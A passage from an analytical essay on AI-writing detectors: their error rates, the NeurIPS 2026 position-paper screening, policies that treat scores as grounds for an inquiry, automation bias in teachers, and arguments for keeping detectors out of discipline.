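Several of these authors are Black, and some of them see a racial pattern in the accusations. Falade said that three Black authors had won major deals in 2026 and then seen them cancelled or disrupted over suspicions of AI use, while popular white writers who openly use it were "still doing fine". Kundizeza suggested that the technology is biased against African writers. A handful of publicised cases cannot show whether detectors flag Black writers more often. Journalists and readers choose whose work to test, and the public hears mainly about prizes and large advances. Even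 if detectors have the same false positive rate for all writers, Black writers will face more false accusations if people test Black prizewinners more readily than others.

### Writing to avoid a flag

Some writers whom nobody has accused also fear being flagged. The journalist Alex Kirshner, whose *Slate* essay The Week excerpts, uses AI and worries that he has begun to absorb its habits. He runs his work through Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences to satisfy what he calls "this new integrity god". McGraw now avoids certain words and constructions, has given up the em dash she learned to use in journalism school, and occasionally leaves out a comma, hoping the inconsistency will look human.

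These changes may not protect her. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that the word "delve", frequent em dashes and lists of three can all make a detector more likely to label text as AI, but that detectors weigh patterns across a whole piece. Removing one of those habits may make little difference to the score. Kirshner tests his revisions, so he can at least see whether they work. A dishonest writer can test generated text in the same way, so a detector that anyone can use before submitting helps both of them pass.

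Other writers have changed how they keep records. Plagiarism Today advises authors to write in software that stores a document's history, keep all notes, disclose any AI use and back everything up. The site now carries an AI disclosure, although its writer doesn't use AI for his articles. This advice is easy to follow when starting a new book, but it comes too late for work already written by hand or in a program that saves only the latest version. The University of Sydney also warns that common AI tools can easily generate fake drafts and revision histories, so an institution that demands these records may burden honest writers who kept none and still accept fabricated ones.

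## The case for acting on a detector's score

An institution that never checks for AI writing has a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 100%. People who want institutions to act on detector scores argue that the missed cases harm honest students, reviewers and readers, who rarely find out. They add that the best current detectors make so few mistakes that refusing to use them now does more harm than using them.

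### Who pays for undetected AI writing

In the British blind test that the University of Sydney described, markers missed nearly all the AI-generated exam answers and gave them higher marks than the students' own. If real students had submitted those answers, an honest classmate competing for a scholarship would have ranked behind people who hadn't done the work. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* mentions other harms from AI text, including lawyers citing invented cases and journalists publishing misleading information.

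In academic publishing, much of the burden of AI-generated text falls on reviewers, who have to check it when authors don't. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, has a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. In a blog post from NeurIPS (2026), the track's chairs call AI-generated text "often slick" and warn that it can differ significantly from what its authors meant.

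In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, Munger (2026) reports that in two months he received three review requests from reputable journals for manuscripts he judged largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, and the authors had disclosed nothing or too little. When he wrote to the editors, they told him he could raise his concerns in a critical review but they would do nothing more. However, Munger relied on his own judgment to identify the manuscripts, and his proposed remedy, rejecting bad articles because they are bad, does not require a detector.

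*AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Nihar Shah, an editor at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, picked ten submissions that were due for rejection without review and invited their authors to talk. Authors attended for seven of the papers. For three of those, they could not answer basic questions, such as what a symbol meant or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract. Shah chose only from papers the journal already meant to reject, so the results cannot be used to estimate how common such authors are.

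Authors may also receive reviews written by AI. Pangram (2025) ran its detector on 70,000 reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and judged 21% of them AI-generated. Pangram sells the detector, and the figure is a count of its own flags. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, in which reviewers had used language models after voluntarily and explicitly agreeing not to. ICML did not use a generic AI-text detector, and a person verified every flagged case.

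None of these accounts measures how much harm a detector would prevent, but they do establish that not testing harms people who did nothing wrong. That harm is usually small for each person, whereas a falsely accused student can lose a degree. The argument therefore holds only if false accusations are very rare.

### The evidence that detectors have improved

Much of the distrust of detectors dates from 2023. Pangram's *Yes, AI detection can be accurate* attributes the early failures to the use of perplexity and burstiness, which it says made detectors unreliable on text from some models. Pangram has an obvious interest in distinguishing newer detectors from early ones, but others have also noticed the change. Nature's *AI-detection tools have made huge leaps forward* (2026) reports that scientists and publishers are testing a new kind of software, and the Reuters Institute notes that Pangram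 tends to score very well in independent evaluations, though it can still be wrong.

Jabarian and Imas, two economists at the University of Chicago, ran one of those evaluations in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). They collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and at about the same length. Jabarian and Imas then tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality) and RoBERTa, a free classifier that OpenAI trained in 2020 on the output of its old model GPT-2.

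Jabarian and Imas point out that vendors don't disclose their thresholds to people who use the detectors through software. For each detector and type of text, the researchers therefore chose the threshold that maximised Youden's J, which is the share of AI passages caught minus the share of human passages flagged. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of human passages flagged and the second is the share of AI passages missed. The ranges cover the types of text and, for misses, the four language models.

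| Detector | Novels and résumés | News and blogs | Reviews | Under 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% / 0% | 0–0.1% / 0–1% | 0.5–0.8% / 0–2% | 0–2.5% / 0–22% |
| GPTZero | 0–0.5% / 0–3.2% | 0.5–1% / 0–4.5% | 1–2.4% / 0.5–7% | 0–3.3% / 0–44% |
| Originality | 0.1–0.3% / 0–0.6% | 0–0.3% / 0–2.1% | 1.7–2.2% / 0–4.5% | not scored consistently |
| RoBERTa | 53–69% / 0.5–22% | 65–78% / 6–29% | 31–52% / 17–51% | 29–49% / 0–44% |

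The worst miss rates in the last column come from very short news passages. The percentages imply that there were only nine of these per model, so Pangram's 22% is two misses. RoBERTa's results support the claim that one detector's failures are weak evidence about another's. A university that had tested only RoBERTa would have been right to reject it, but not to reject every detector on that evidence.

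These thresholds overstate every detector's accuracy, because the researchers tuned them on the same passages they used for scoring. Pangram's best threshold was 1.0 for novels and about 0.002 for restaurant reviews, and no university would know to make that adjustment. With a single threshold of 0.5 for everything, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% and missed between 0.3% and 2.9%. Originality flagged 0.1% but missed between 3% and 37%. Pangram's result thus holds up without the tuning, although zero false positives in 1,992 passages are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%. After the researchers rewrote the AI passages with a humanizer, StealthGPT, Pangram still missed at most 5%, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%.

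### The policy cap

A threshold of 0.5 means something different in each product, so setting every detector to the same number doesn't allow a fair comparison. Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution start from a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will tolerate. Suppose a school sets its cap at 0.5% before comparing products. It runs each detector on texts known to be written by people, and raises the threshold until the detector flags no more than 0.5% of them. It then compares what share of AI texts each detector misses at its threshold.

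With a cap of 0.5% on the share of human passages wrongly flagged, Pangram missed at most 0.4% of the AI passages from any model, Originality missed between 0.8% and 23%, and GPTZero missed all of them. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed only 0.2% to 2.9%. At every fixed threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, GPTZero flagged the same 0.71% of human passages, about fourteen texts, apparently because it scored them as high as AI text. No threshold could clear enough of those texts to meet the 0.5% cap without clearing the AI passages too. GPTZero would therefore be useless to a school that insisted on 0.5%, but nearly as good as Pangram for one that accepted 1%.

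The researchers also tried a cap of 0.01%, or one false flag in 10,000 texts. Their corpus is too small to test that cap, since one false flag among 1,992 passages is already 0.05%. Pangram exceeded the cap, but it must have made only one false flag.

The right cap on false flags depends on how much harm they do. In an interview for Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research*, Jabarian recommends a strict cap for schools and a looser one for restaurant reviews and social media, where a mistake does less damage. He is a native French speaker who uses AI tools to correct his grammar and spelling, and he thinks nobody should punish him for it. He and Imas expect a strict cap to spare writers who use AI this way but to miss more AI-generated text. Their experiment did not test this, because their corpus contained no human text with AI corrections.

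It also contained no student essays, academic papers or poems, and the researchers did not compare native with non-native writers. Half of the human passages came from novels published before 2000. All six sources are public datasets, which a detector's developers could have used for training. Emily Bender, writing about Pangram's later report of no false flags among 25,996 student essays, warns that perfect results usually make researchers in her field suspect a fault in the test, such as test data that leaked into the training data. The same suspicion applies here, though the blogger's forty-five scanned books, which had never existed in digital form, suggest that memorisation is not the whole explanation. For students, the evidence has to come from student writing, and a small test had similar results. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*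 reports that Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays in a set of 81 but struggled with partly AI-written ones.

Jabarian and Imas don't expect their results to last, because language models, humanizers and detectors all keep changing. They want regular public audits, like the stress tests that regulators run on banks, so that institutions can reset their thresholds.

### How NeurIPS screened its position papers

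The NeurIPS position-paper chairs put much of this view into practice in 2026. They required human authors to have substantially written the final paper and limited AI to "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes", though authors could use AI in the underlying research. At submission, authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

The chairs then ran Pangram 3.3.2 on the submissions, with its default windows of about 250 to 350 words. A paper's score was the percentage of its windows flagged as AI. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%.

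The chairs found this surprisingly high and looked for signs of false positives. As a control, they ran Pangram on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing held before ChatGPT's release. FAccT papers resemble position papers, but none of the 159 scored as high as 50%, whereas 8.2% of the 2025 NeurIPS position papers had scored 100%. If the style of position papers were causing false positives, Pangram should have flagged similar shares of both sets.

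The chairs also worried that a few AI-written sentences might get a whole 300-word window flagged, so they tried smaller windows, first on ten position papers that they had ChatGPT write. With windows of about 100 words, the average score of these papers fell from 100% to 91%, and only seven of the ten still reached 90%. With 50-word windows, none did. The chairs chose 100 words. Among the real submissions, this reduced the share scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%, but the share scoring at least 50% fell only from 70.5% to 62.3%.

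Finally, they tested what kinds of AI use Pangram would flag. They took a random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 alter or replace it in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages after proofreading or light copy-editing, but it flagged passages that the model had written or substantially rewritten. When the model completed a human passage, Pangram never flagged the result if AI had written 20% or less of the text. The chairs classed heavy line editing and translation as borderline under their rule.

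They combined the scores with other information to decide what to do with each paper:

| Decision | Score with 100-word windows | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection, no ordinary appeal | 90% or more | none | 77 |
| Rejection, no ordinary appeal | 80% or more | an author had another rejected paper, or several solo papers with at least one above this score | 79 |
| Rejection, no ordinary appeal | 50% or more | the author declared no AI use or made no declaration | 22 |
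| Rejection unless the authors supply evidence | 80% to 90% | none | 123 |

(About 123 submissions scored 90% or more, so the chairs presumably counted the other 46 under the second or third rule.)

The chairs rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, and asked for process records for another 123. Their authors had until 15 June, less than two weeks after the blog post, to share a version history and identify a version from before any AI editing, the version just after the heaviest AI editing and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes.

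### Objections to the screening

Ten passages is a small sample. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged a quarter of lightly edited passages, it would have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the ten. The chairs can answer that they rejected nobody over a single passage. A 6,000-word paper has about 60 windows, and randomly scattered errors would almost never affect 80% of them. But errors caused by an author's style would recur throughout the paper, and ten authors are too few to estimate how often that happens.

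Nobody can calculate the error rate among the 178, because nobody knows which submissions were AI-generated, but the control sample limits it. None of the 159 control papers scored 50% or more with the default windows, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9%. At that rate, about 18 of 969 human-written papers would score that high, whereas more than 680 submissions did. Unless human writing in the field has changed greatly since 2022, AI must have supplied text in most of them. This is strong evidence about the group, but it doesn't show which authors, if any, are innocent.

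A high detector score is weaker evidence of rule-breaking than of heavy AI use. An author could work out every claim alone and then have a model reword the whole paper, which might produce the same score as a paper that the model invented. The chairs acknowledge that responsible heavy users and rule-breakers are "often indistinguishable". They also had to choose a cutoff, and about 300 papers that scored at least 50% faced no action.

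Two of the conditions in the table could make a false positive worse. An author who truthfully declared no AI use was rejected without ordinary appeal if the paper scored 55%, while one who admitted some use could pass with the same score. A mismatch between the declaration and the score is a sensible sign of dishonesty when the author did use AI, but after a false positive the rule penalizes an author for telling the truth. The rule about other rejected papers has a similar weakness, because Pangram may have wrongly flagged the same author's style twice.

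In early June, a rejected researcher raised a different complaint on the Reddit forum r/MachineLearning. PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, a summary of the post, reports that the researcher ran Pangram on papers by the track's chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%. The researcher concluded only that such scores are a poor basis for rejection, not that the chairs had used AI. None of these papers reached 80%, so under their own rules the chairs would have rejected one only if it scored above 50% and an author had failed to declare AI use. The scores are also hard to interpret without knowing when the chairs wrote the papers. A score of 69% might be correct for a paper from 2025, but for one from before ChatGPT it would be a serious false positive and would contradict the FAccT control.

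The demand for process records moves the burden of proof to authors, and the chairs defend this openly. They argue that the research community shouldn't have to take on the work of making finer distinctions among borderline cases when authors could have limited their AI use or documented it. They say there were too many apparent violations to rely on authors' declarations alone, and they expect process records to become the default. This reasoning is fair to authors who used AI heavily, since they knew about the rule and chose the risk, but it is less fair to someone who used none and wrote in a program that keeps no history. That author has no "pre-AI" version to identify, although the chairs said they might consider equivalent evidence.

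### What defenders of this view must show

To justify penalties based on a detector's score, an institution first needs to know the false positive rate on its own kind of writing, with the detector's version, window size and threshold fixed in advance. Showing that this rate is below 0.5% is not difficult. If a university ran the detector on 600 randomly chosen student essays from before ChatGPT and it flagged none, the true rate would very probably be below that limit. Supporting a limit of 0.01% in the same way would take about 30,000 essays. The university would also have to check that the detector doesn't repeatedly flag the same students by mistake.

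A low false positive rate would settle only whether AI produced the words. The institution must still show that the flagged text breaks its rule, and that penalizing people without further inquiry prevents enough harm to outweigh the mistakes an inquiry would have caught. ICML had a person verify every case when it rejected 497 papers because their designated reviewers had broken the ban on AI. NeurIPS could get some of this evidence from the 123 authors it asked for records. If many of them produced convincing records, a score between 80% and 90% would be a poor reason to reject a paper. NeurIPS can't run the same check on the 178 papers rejected without ordinary appeal.

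## The case for using a score only to open an inquiry

Much official guidance on detectors lets a teacher or editor examine a flagged text more closely but forbids punishing the writer without other evidence. Under that guidance, NeurIPS could not have rejected those 178 papers. Turnitin warns in its guide that a score should not be "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". Turnitin's *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high?* describes the score as a good starting point for a conversation and leaves the final decision to the instructor. This is reasonable advice from a company that cannot see how a student worked, but it also makes the instructor responsible when a flag is wrong.

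Universities have written similar rules. Michigan State University's *MSU Guidelines for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Generative AI) Tools* discourage detectors in general but permit instructors to use one if they first tell students how they will interpret the results and what consequences may follow. The results count as "potential indicators" and may never be the sole basis for "academic or grading decisions". The University of Melbourne's staff guidance, *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*, applies the restriction earlier, requiring staff to have evidence besides a high score before they accuse anyone.

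The machine-learning conference ICLR adopted a stricter version of this rule for its 2026 papers. It announced in November 2025 that it would use detectors to "help triage" submissions and pass suspicious ones to area chairs, the researchers who oversee the reviewing. It would act only if an area chair found concrete evidence of a breach, such as false claims or references to papers that don't exist. By contrast, *Clarkesworld* editor Neil Clarke told NPR that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." Under that rule, an innocent writer would still lose the sale.

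The wording of these rules affects how much a score can count once an inquiry has begun. If a university only bans convicting on a score alone, a panel can still convict on a score plus one weak piece of evidence. ICLR's rule for papers prevents this by requiring the area chair's evidence to be enough without the score. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues for training and responsible use instead of bans, and for rules that a whole institution agrees on. Without shared rules, each instructor decides how much weight to give a flag.

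### Choosing what to examine

The argument for this compromise is partly about time. At the hypothetical university with a 2% base rate, the detector flagged 1,700 of the 100,000 essays correctly and 980 wrongly. Suppose investigators examine each flagged essay, clear nine in ten of the innocent students and mistakenly clear two in ten of the guilty. They would uphold 1,360 correct flags and 98 false ones, so 93% of their findings would be right, compared with 63% of the flags. At two hours per essay the work would take about 5,400 hours, whereas examining every essay would take 200,000. (The investigators' success rates are invented.)

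ICLR 2026 received 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, and ICLR concluded that people alone could not consistently find the bad ones. The organisers ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. They asked the chairs to treat this as one aspect of a review's quality, much as they would treat a review that was far too short. They did not intend to penalise reviewers who had used a language model to polish sound judgments.

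Evidence from outside the detector can also show that a flag is wrong. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) describes an instructor named Hahn who met with a student after Turnitin flagged a paper. The student didn't know the meeting was about AI but immediately produced drafts and PDFs with highlighted passages, and Hahn decided that the detector was wrong. In another case, Turnitin flagged most of a paper after Hahn had worked with the student on its outline and drafts. Using a score only to open an inquiry depends on two conditions that were met here, an instructor willing to change his mind and students who had left traces of their work.

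### What a score does to the person who reads it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (Du, Liu and Xian, 2026) tested whether a detector's report changes how teachers judge a paper. The study gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese course paper on online education, of middling quality, with a report from an invented detector called AcademicCheck. Each teacher's report was randomly assigned to rate the paper as either 7% or 87% AI. Half the reports also showed four of the paper's sentences in red, with a note asking for review. These sentences were formulaic but contained no obvious errors.

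| Report | Mark out of 100 | Logical structure (1–7) | Readiness to intervene (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% AI, no red | 73.3 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 7% AI, red sentences | 71.9 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 87% AI, no red | 60.6 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 87% AI, red sentences | 51.6 | 2.9 | 5.7 |

Part of this response is sensible, because "readiness to intervene" included asking the student to explain how they wrote the paper, and a teacher who sees 87% has a reason to ask. But teachers who saw the high score also rated the argument's structure lower, although it was equally well organised in every group. They took off nearly 13 marks, or 22 when they also saw the red sentences, without making an allegation or hearing from the student. A rule about misconduct findings doesn't prevent this penalty. At the University of Melbourne, students can't see the AI report, so a student who lost marks this way might never learn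 why.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in ordinary teaching. As Du and colleagues point out, 7% and 87% are extreme scores, and the teachers knew nothing about the student. Only 16 of the 214 teachers had used a detector or an AI plagiarism checker before. Every group saw a report, so the high score may have lowered marks, the low score may have raised them, or both. The teachers also did not have to decide whether the student had cheated. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on editors or peer reviewers, or to have measured how often investigators overturn flags that are known to be false.

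*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a grading experiment that comes closer to that last question. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise already marked 5 out of 10. A checklist stated which of the five answers were correct, so anyone could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had.

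When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, and those who thought it came from AI ended up 1.6 points away. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. A false flag resembles the harsh error, since both count against the student. But both groups left about half of the three-point error in place, so having any earlier verdict mattered more than whether a machine had produced it. They did so even with the correct answers in front of them, which a teacher reviewing a false flag doesn't have.

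Deference to the AI mark appeared strongest among younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers, though the differences between groups were uncertain. Megalokonomou said in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to fail. If she is right, the warnings on detector reports won't do much by themselves to reduce overreliance.

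*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Participants in an online fact-checking experiment did the same, largely because they overrated their own information (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026). But they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. An investigator could therefore distrust detectors in principle and still read a file less carefully when its score is 98% than when it is 55%.

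How a system presents its output also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several displays of a fact-checking assistant on claims about which the AI model was unsure. The displays people relied on most were helpful when the model was right and misleading when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence, alongside search results, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the model had judged correctly, and did not lower it on the others (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). A detector can't offer the same display because it has no source document to show, and the sentences it highlights only repeat its verdict on smaller parts of the text.

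### Readers who recognise AI writing

Human review is less effective because reviewers cannot reliably recognise AI writing without help. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, gave high-school teachers pairs of essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT. The teachers identified the ChatGPT essay about 70% of the time (Kiderra, 2023, *Study shows that even confident educators have trouble recognizing AI-generated essays*). Their task was easier than judging a single flagged essay, because they knew that exactly one essay in each pair was by ChatGPT.

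Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found a group who did far better. They hired freelancers to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, label each one human or AI, and write a paragraph explaining the choice. Four readers who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. That is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5. Five readers who often used language models for writing caught 93% of the AI articles in the same batch and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. They rated their confidence only slightly higher, at 4.4, so an institution can't pick good judges by asking how sure they are.

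The five experienced readers judged 300 articles in all, half of them AI-generated. Their majority vote was wrong once, when it missed an article by OpenAI's o1-pro model. It stayed accurate when the researchers paraphrased AI articles or told the model to avoid the signs these readers had said they looked for. On the same 300 articles, Pangram's standard model missed three AI articles and flagged three human ones. The readers' vote flagged no human articles, but with only 150 of them in the test, its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 2%.

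Individual readers were less reliable than the vote. One of the five wrongly flagged 9 of 30 human articles in the batch that tested Claude, a model that reader had never used. Another caught none of the 30 disguised AI articles because the model's slang and contractions seemed human. The readers looked for different signs, such as overused words, invented names or quotations that all sounded alike. This helps explain why voting cancelled so many of their mistakes. Novices tended to mistake unusual vocabulary or a neutral tone for signs of AI. Experienced readers sometimes wrongly flagged human articles that contained words such as "crucial".

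The study gives good reason to think that skilled review is possible, but Russell and colleagues took all the human articles from professional American publications and did not test student essays. Language models have also changed since early 2025. Subject expertise does not replace skill in spotting AI text. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms of AI-generated written content*, five healthcare educators and researchers sorted article introductions into five categories, from fully human to fully AI. They were right 19% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Their task was harder than the one in Russell's study because three of the categories mixed human and AI work, but academic investigators often face mixed texts too.

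Russell and colleagues paid about $2 per reading, or about $10 for five readings of an article. At that rate, checking the hypothetical university's 2,680 flagged essays would cost about $27,000. A bigger problem is that most universities leave the second reading to one marker, whose ability to recognize AI text nobody has tested.

### Flag and evidence at Melbourne

*The Algorithm on Trial*, an investigation of the University of Melbourne by the student magazine Farrago, describes how an inquiry can work in practice. One student received a formal allegation in March, four months after submitting an essay. The evidence was a Turnitin report of more than 50% AI and some inconsistent referencing. The Zoom hearing lasted about five minutes. By the student's account, the panel asked only whether they could think of any reason why their writing "might have come up as AI generated", and it conceded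 that the detection technology was unreliable. The university dropped the allegation the following week.

This is one anonymous account, and the inquiry decided in the student's favour. Still, the university had technically followed its rule, because inconsistent referencing counts as a second piece of evidence. Many students who write every word themselves reference inconsistently, so this evidence added little to the score. The panel also asked the student to explain the detector's behaviour, which no student can do. Asking about the essay's argument or sources could have produced real evidence. The university learned only one answer between making the allegation and withdrawing it, so it could have spared the student months of worry.

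A tutor told Farrago that early investigations relied heavily on Turnitin, and that a score of 20% or 30% was enough to raise the matter with the course convenor. Staff now have to investigate more for themselves. The tutor is paid for 30 minutes per essay but says that properly analysing whether AI wrote it takes about two hours. Cases are backlogged by several months, and markers feel pressure to refer fewer of them. If the university doesn't pay for those two hours, markers must work unpaid, ignore the flag, or pass it on with whatever else they noticed in half an hour.

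### What could count as independent evidence

Melbourne's guidance lists other evidence for staff to look for, including false references, differences from a student's previous work, unusual file metadata and leftover chatbot text such as "regenerate text". Staff may also ask for drafts or discuss the essay with the student. Evidence is useful to the extent that it could point to a different conclusion than the score. The table compares the main kinds of evidence.

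| Evidence | Who can produce it | How it can mislead against an honest writer | How it can clear a dishonest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts and version history | Usually only the writer | The writer worked on paper or saved only the final file | The writer retyped AI text slowly, or had AI invent drafts |
| Oral examination | Examiner and writer together | Nerves, weak spoken English or a long delay spoil the answers | The writer studied the AI text beforehand |
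| Invented references | The institution | The writer garbled a citation or translated a title | The writer checked the references |
| Earlier work | Usually the institution | The writer improved, had help or changed genre | AI wrote the earlier work too |

Invented references are the most independent of these, because a reader can check whether a paper exists without judging anybody's style. ICLR used software to compare references with bibliographic databases and the web. It produced many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs checked the flagged references and the program chairs checked them all again. At least three people examined each paper before ICLR rejected it, and authors could appeal. Reviewers who knew that the software had flagged a reference could still test the result by looking for the publication. An invented reference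 proves that an author was careless or dishonest with sources, but not that AI wrote the rest of the paper. Checking references also won't catch people who cheat carefully, because they will leave no invented ones.

A version history can be much more informative about authorship, as the Caine Prize investigation showed, but having one is stronger evidence of innocence than lacking one is of guilt. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of honest students and 10% of dishonest ones can produce a convincing history. Producing one then multiplies the odds of innocence by seven, while failing to produce one only triples the odds of guilt, because 30% of honest students can't produce one either. If a university tells students at the start of term to keep their drafts, a missing history becomes stronger evidence of guilt, and honest students get a fair chance to protect themselves.

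An oral examination tests whether the writer understands the text. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* explains that staff may ask how a student developed the argument and what sources they used. Somebody who can't define a symbol in their own paper, like some of the authors Nihar Shah interviewed, has a serious problem no matter who wrote it. But a student who worked out the argument and had a model write the prose would probably pass. Whether that is the right result depends on the assignment's rules. The examination should come soon after submission, because four months later an honest student may have forgotten why they chose a particular source.

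Comparing a flagged essay with the student's earlier work requires nothing from the student. The University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* recommends comparing style, complexity, argument and use of sources, and says this takes longer than relying on a score but is fairer. The comparison is not fully independent of the score, because if the new essay is unusually smooth and formulaic, the detector and the teacher may both be reacting to the same sentences.

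Procedure partly determines who has to produce the evidence. Washington State University's *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI* requires the instructor to gather it, notify the student and try to arrange a meeting before reporting the case. The instructor then decides whether a violation is "more likely than not", and the student can appeal to a hearing board. By arithmetic alone, a flag with a predictive value of 63% would meet that standard, so the standard by itself doesn't prevent a finding against a student based only on a score. The boards evidently wanted more evidence than that, since Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) reports that a third of their AI cases from 2023 to 2025 ended in "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence.

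At Melbourne, too, staff must find evidence before they make an allegation. But they may first ask the student for drafts in a meeting that doesn't formally count as an allegation. A student who has no drafts looks more suspicious after the meeting, even though the university has found no evidence. Australian Catholic University took this approach much further by requesting notes and search histories. At both universities, flagged students had to produce evidence, although the rules made that the university's responsibility.

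### A reviewer who has seen the score

A reviewer who has seen the score can easily count the same evidence twice. At the hypothetical university with the 2% base rate, the odds that a flagged essay is AI-generated are about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%. The reviewer then notices formulaic phrasing, which is, say, five times as common in AI essays as in human ones, and becomes 90% sure. If that phrasing is what triggered the flag, it isn't new evidence, and the probability is still 63%. The radiologists made this kind of mistake when they treated their own information and the AI's prediction as statistically independent.

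A more accurate detector makes it harder for reviewers to stay careful. With a false positive rate of 0.01% and the same base rate, about one flag in 175 is false, so a reviewer who upheld every flag without reading the essays would be right more than 99% of the time. The inquiry exists to find the writers who were wrongly flagged, but after a hundred correct flags in a row, few people would examine the next essay as though its author might be innocent.

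Du and colleagues suggest that teachers finish marking before they open the detector's report. This keeps the score from influencing the mark without adding work, but it doesn't make the later inquiry independent, because even an investigator who hasn't seen the score knows the essay was flagged. A university could hide this by mixing flagged essays with unflagged ones and having experienced readers judge them all without scores. If the readers picked out the flagged essays no more often than the rest, either they lacked the skill or the text gave little support for the flags, and their review wouldn't justify a penalty in either case. Adding one unflagged essay for every flagged one would double the reading, and Melbourne pays its markers for only a quarter of the hours that one of them says a single investigation takes.

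## The case for keeping detectors out of discipline

A university that lacks the resources to review every flag fairly could stop using detectors. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) argue in *Heads we win, tails you lose* that education should not use AI-text detectors at all. Several universities have switched theirs off. People who hold this view also reject using a score only to open an inquiry, because they doubt that an inquiry can correct a false flag.

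### A score that nobody can check

Bassett and colleagues, most of whom work at Australian universities, acknowledge that spam filters and medical tests also make mistakes, but they argue that people can check those results by other means. Someone can read a message in the spam folder to see whether it is spam, whereas no second test shows who wrote an essay at home. A student accused of plagiarism can dispute the match, but one accused on a detector's score can usually only repeat that the work is their own.

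The paper also rejects most of the ways staff try to confirm a flag. A marker who looks for formulaic phrasing after seeing a score will probably find some, because it is common in human academic prose. The paper compares agreement among several detectors to agreement among phrenologists, and it gives little weight to confessions, which students may make under pressure. It accepts that invented references suggest AI use, but points out that a university can punish those as misconduct without deciding whether AI wrote the essay.

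Some of these objections go too far. Detectors that use different methods can correct one another's mistakes, and a student who explains in detail how they used a chatbot has supplied real evidence. Another objection is that detectors tested on old essays may misjudge today's students, who read a lot of AI prose and may pick up its habits. A university could test this by collecting new essays written under supervision. But even a low error rate across many essays doesn't help an innocent student show that their own essay was misjudged.

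Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), which recommends that instructors at the Canadian university avoid detectors, adds an argument about the standard of proof. It cites a calculation by Bassett and colleagues for a detector that catches 90% of AI papers and flags 1% of human ones. Depending on how many students use AI, the share of correct flags could be below 50% or above 95%. By the formula for predictive value, those limits correspond to about 1% and 17% of papers being written by AI. The low end is unlikely for take-home essays today, but even if AI wrote 10% of papers, a panel that accepted every flag on the balance of probabilities would find against one innocent student for every ten guilty ones.

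Even a detector that identified AI text perfectly might flag the wrong students. *The Question of AI Detection*, by Webb-Davies, who advises staff at Oxford on AI, describes two students. One dictates sophisticated ideas to an AI tool, which helps with the phrasing and structure. The other takes ideas, arguments and sources from AI without thinking about them, then rewrites everything in their own words. A perfect detector would tend to flag the first student and clear the second, which is the wrong way round if the assignment is meant to test thinking.

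### What Washington State counted

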